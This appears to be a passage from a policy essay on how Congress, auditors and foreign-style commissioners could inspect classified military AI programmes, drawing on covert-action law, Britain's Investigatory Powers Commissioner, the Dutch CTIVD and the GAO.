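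If the covert action law were applied to AI, senior officials would approve the riskiest uses in writing and Congress would be notified. Gillibrand's bill has much the same structure. But the covert action law also requires agencies to give the intelligence committees any material they request about an operation, with due regard for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An AI law that copied this requirement would let a committee request a model's test results, which is more access than notice provides but less than direct inspection. The requirement covers only material that government bodies hold, so a committee might be unable to obtain training records that never left the contractor.

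A duty to notify Congress also depends on officials complying with it. In January 1986, President Reagan signed a finding on arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. Legislators learned about the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the deals. Congress tightened the notification law in 1991.

The same law partly addresses Patel's objection that AI models run continuously while covert actions are separate events. It requires notice of significant changes to an operation, and an AI version of the law could count retraining or a new mission as a significant change. The definition of "significant" would have to be narrow enough to prevent a notice every month.

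Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, which would let a few legislators and their staff build up expertise. A precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee became one of the most powerful in Congress, but critics thought it too fond of the industry it supervised, which is a danger for any specialised overseer.

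A congressional committee on AI now has some support, but not from many of the people who would lose power to it. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, then lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not given a view. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, but it cannot issue subpoenas.

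### The White House accord and state laws

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 gives no one a right to inspect a company's work. A company that excluded its outside auditor would be breaking a promise but not the law, and the government could also keep the auditor out of classified work.

Some arrangements may go further in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. A secret agreement could include real inspections, but Congress would struggle to rely on one it had not seen.

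State laws can't do much more inside a classified programme. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't require the annual independent audits that OpenAI has said it supports, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even if a state did require audits, it could not grant the auditors security clearances for secret work, and the Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the federal government's operations.

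A state audit could still help indirectly by finding a fault in a commercial model before its developer adapted it for a closed network. Federal law may soon affect how much states can do. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audit requirements for AI that helps build new models.

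### Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner

The British Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees how the intelligence agencies, the police and other bodies use surveillance powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, people who work for those bodies must give the Commissioner the documents and help required for an inspection, including access to their systems. A panel of technical experts advises on new technology. The Commissioner or another judge must also approve most warrants for intrusive surveillance, which gives agencies a reason to cooperate.

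This combination did not prevent a serious failure at MI5, the domestic security service. In February 2019, MI5 told the Commissioner, Lord Justice Fulford, about serious problems in the computer systems where it stored intercepted material. It could not be sure that staff were deleting data when the law required. Fulford concluded that the way MI5 had held the data was "undoubtedly unlawful". In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance found serious failings dating back to late 2014.

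Fulford's office and its predecessors had inspected MI5 for years, but the Commissioner learned of the problem because MI5 reported it. The fault lay in the design of a complicated system, and an inspector reading warrants would be unlikely to find it. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because a model's faults are even harder to spot in paperwork. Once told, however, Fulford could send inspectors to examine the systems and did not have to rely on MI5's account of the repairs.

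The Commissioner's remit covers surveillance powers, so a model that identifies tanks for the British army would normally fall outside it, however risky the model was.

### Direct access in the Netherlands

The CTIVD, the Dutch committee that reviews the civilian and military intelligence and security services, has direct access by law to their systems, so its investigators can search the records themselves instead of asking an official to select files. In the A-12 case, an investigator with such access could have found the higher cost estimates that Jo Ann Vines never asked to see.

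The committee has used this access to find technical faults as well as legal ones. In 2018, after a new intelligence law took effect, it reported a high risk of unlawful conduct in several areas, including automated data analysis, because the services had not yet built the necessary controls into their systems. It could identify these faults without proof that a particular citizen had been harmed.

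Getting the services to act has been harder. In 2020 the CTIVD criticised how they handled bulk datasets, which mostly contain information about people of no interest to the services. Its findings in such reviews were not binding, and the services kept much of the data. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, then filed a complaint. Dutch law makes the committee's rulings on complaints binding, and in 2022 it ordered the services to delete five datasets. A temporary law has since given the committee binding powers over some cyber operations.

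An American version of the law would have to require accounts for overseers on the contractor's servers as well as the agency's systems. Most of a model's training records are likely to be on the contractor's servers, which can't be reached through the agency's systems.

### Presidential control, delay and staff

It is unsettled how far Congress can regulate access to classified information over a President's objection. Defenders of executive power argue that Congress cannot give anyone a right to such information, because the President controls it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court wrote that this authority comes mainly from the Constitution and exists apart from any grant by Congress. But the Court also wrote that courts are reluctant to interfere unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has regulated nuclear secrets since 1946, and the Constitution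 also lets it fund the armed forces and make rules for them.

In the closest precedent, a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T in 1976 for letters in which the FBI had asked for help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it. The appeals court declined to rule entirely for either side and pushed them to negotiate limited access for congressional staff. The dispute lasted more than two years, about as long as one of the AI agreements of 2025.

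Congressional committees can already subpoena AI contractors, and some of the new Democratic chairs seem keen to do so. President Trump has anticipated this. Defense Daily reported that he directed federal contractors and subcontractors to notify and work with the White House when Congress requests information about their federal work. A contractor that might have answered in a week now has a reason to wait for White House officials, who may object.

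Strengthening an overseer inside the executive branch would raise fewer constitutional problems. Congress created the Secretary's power to forbid inspector general audits and could narrow it, for example by letting an audit begin while the Secretary's objections went to the committees. The President could still order the inspector general to stop, but that decision would be much more visible.

The second objection is that oversight will slow the United States down while rivals field new systems. This is a fair criticism of some of these rules. The HALO Act requires a new review whenever a system's algorithms materially change. If a contractor made such changes monthly and each review took 30 days, every version would be nearly obsolete by the time the military could use it. Gillibrand's 15-day notice causes less delay, especially since the Secretary can give it afterwards in an emergency,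 but her approval process could take months.

Auditors can inspect a programme without delaying it. They can compare training files with test images while engineers work on the next version, and the programme stops only if somebody decides that the results are bad enough to halt it. The objection that oversight slows development therefore applies mainly to advance approval, on which both bills rely heavily, and only weakly to a right to inspect.

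The third objection is that Congress lacks the staff to use what it receives. The volume looks manageable. If the eight companies with agreements from May 2026 each produced one incident notice and one update a month, a committee would get 192 documents a year. An aide who spent two days on each would need 384 working days, so two aides could handle them. It would be harder to find two who hold the necessary clearances and understand the notices. Congress used to get technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

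Congress could ease this problem by giving GAO a statutory right of access to the model, its training records and the contractor's staff. An agency head can currently withhold the files, and some agreements leave the company's records closed. GAO already employs scientists and engineers and can hire more. A committee that reads "the model performed well in testing" may not know what to ask next, whereas a GAO specialist could run the model on new images and explain the result. GAO would have to compete with other employers for the few cleared experts, so Congress would probably have to start with the most dangerous systems.
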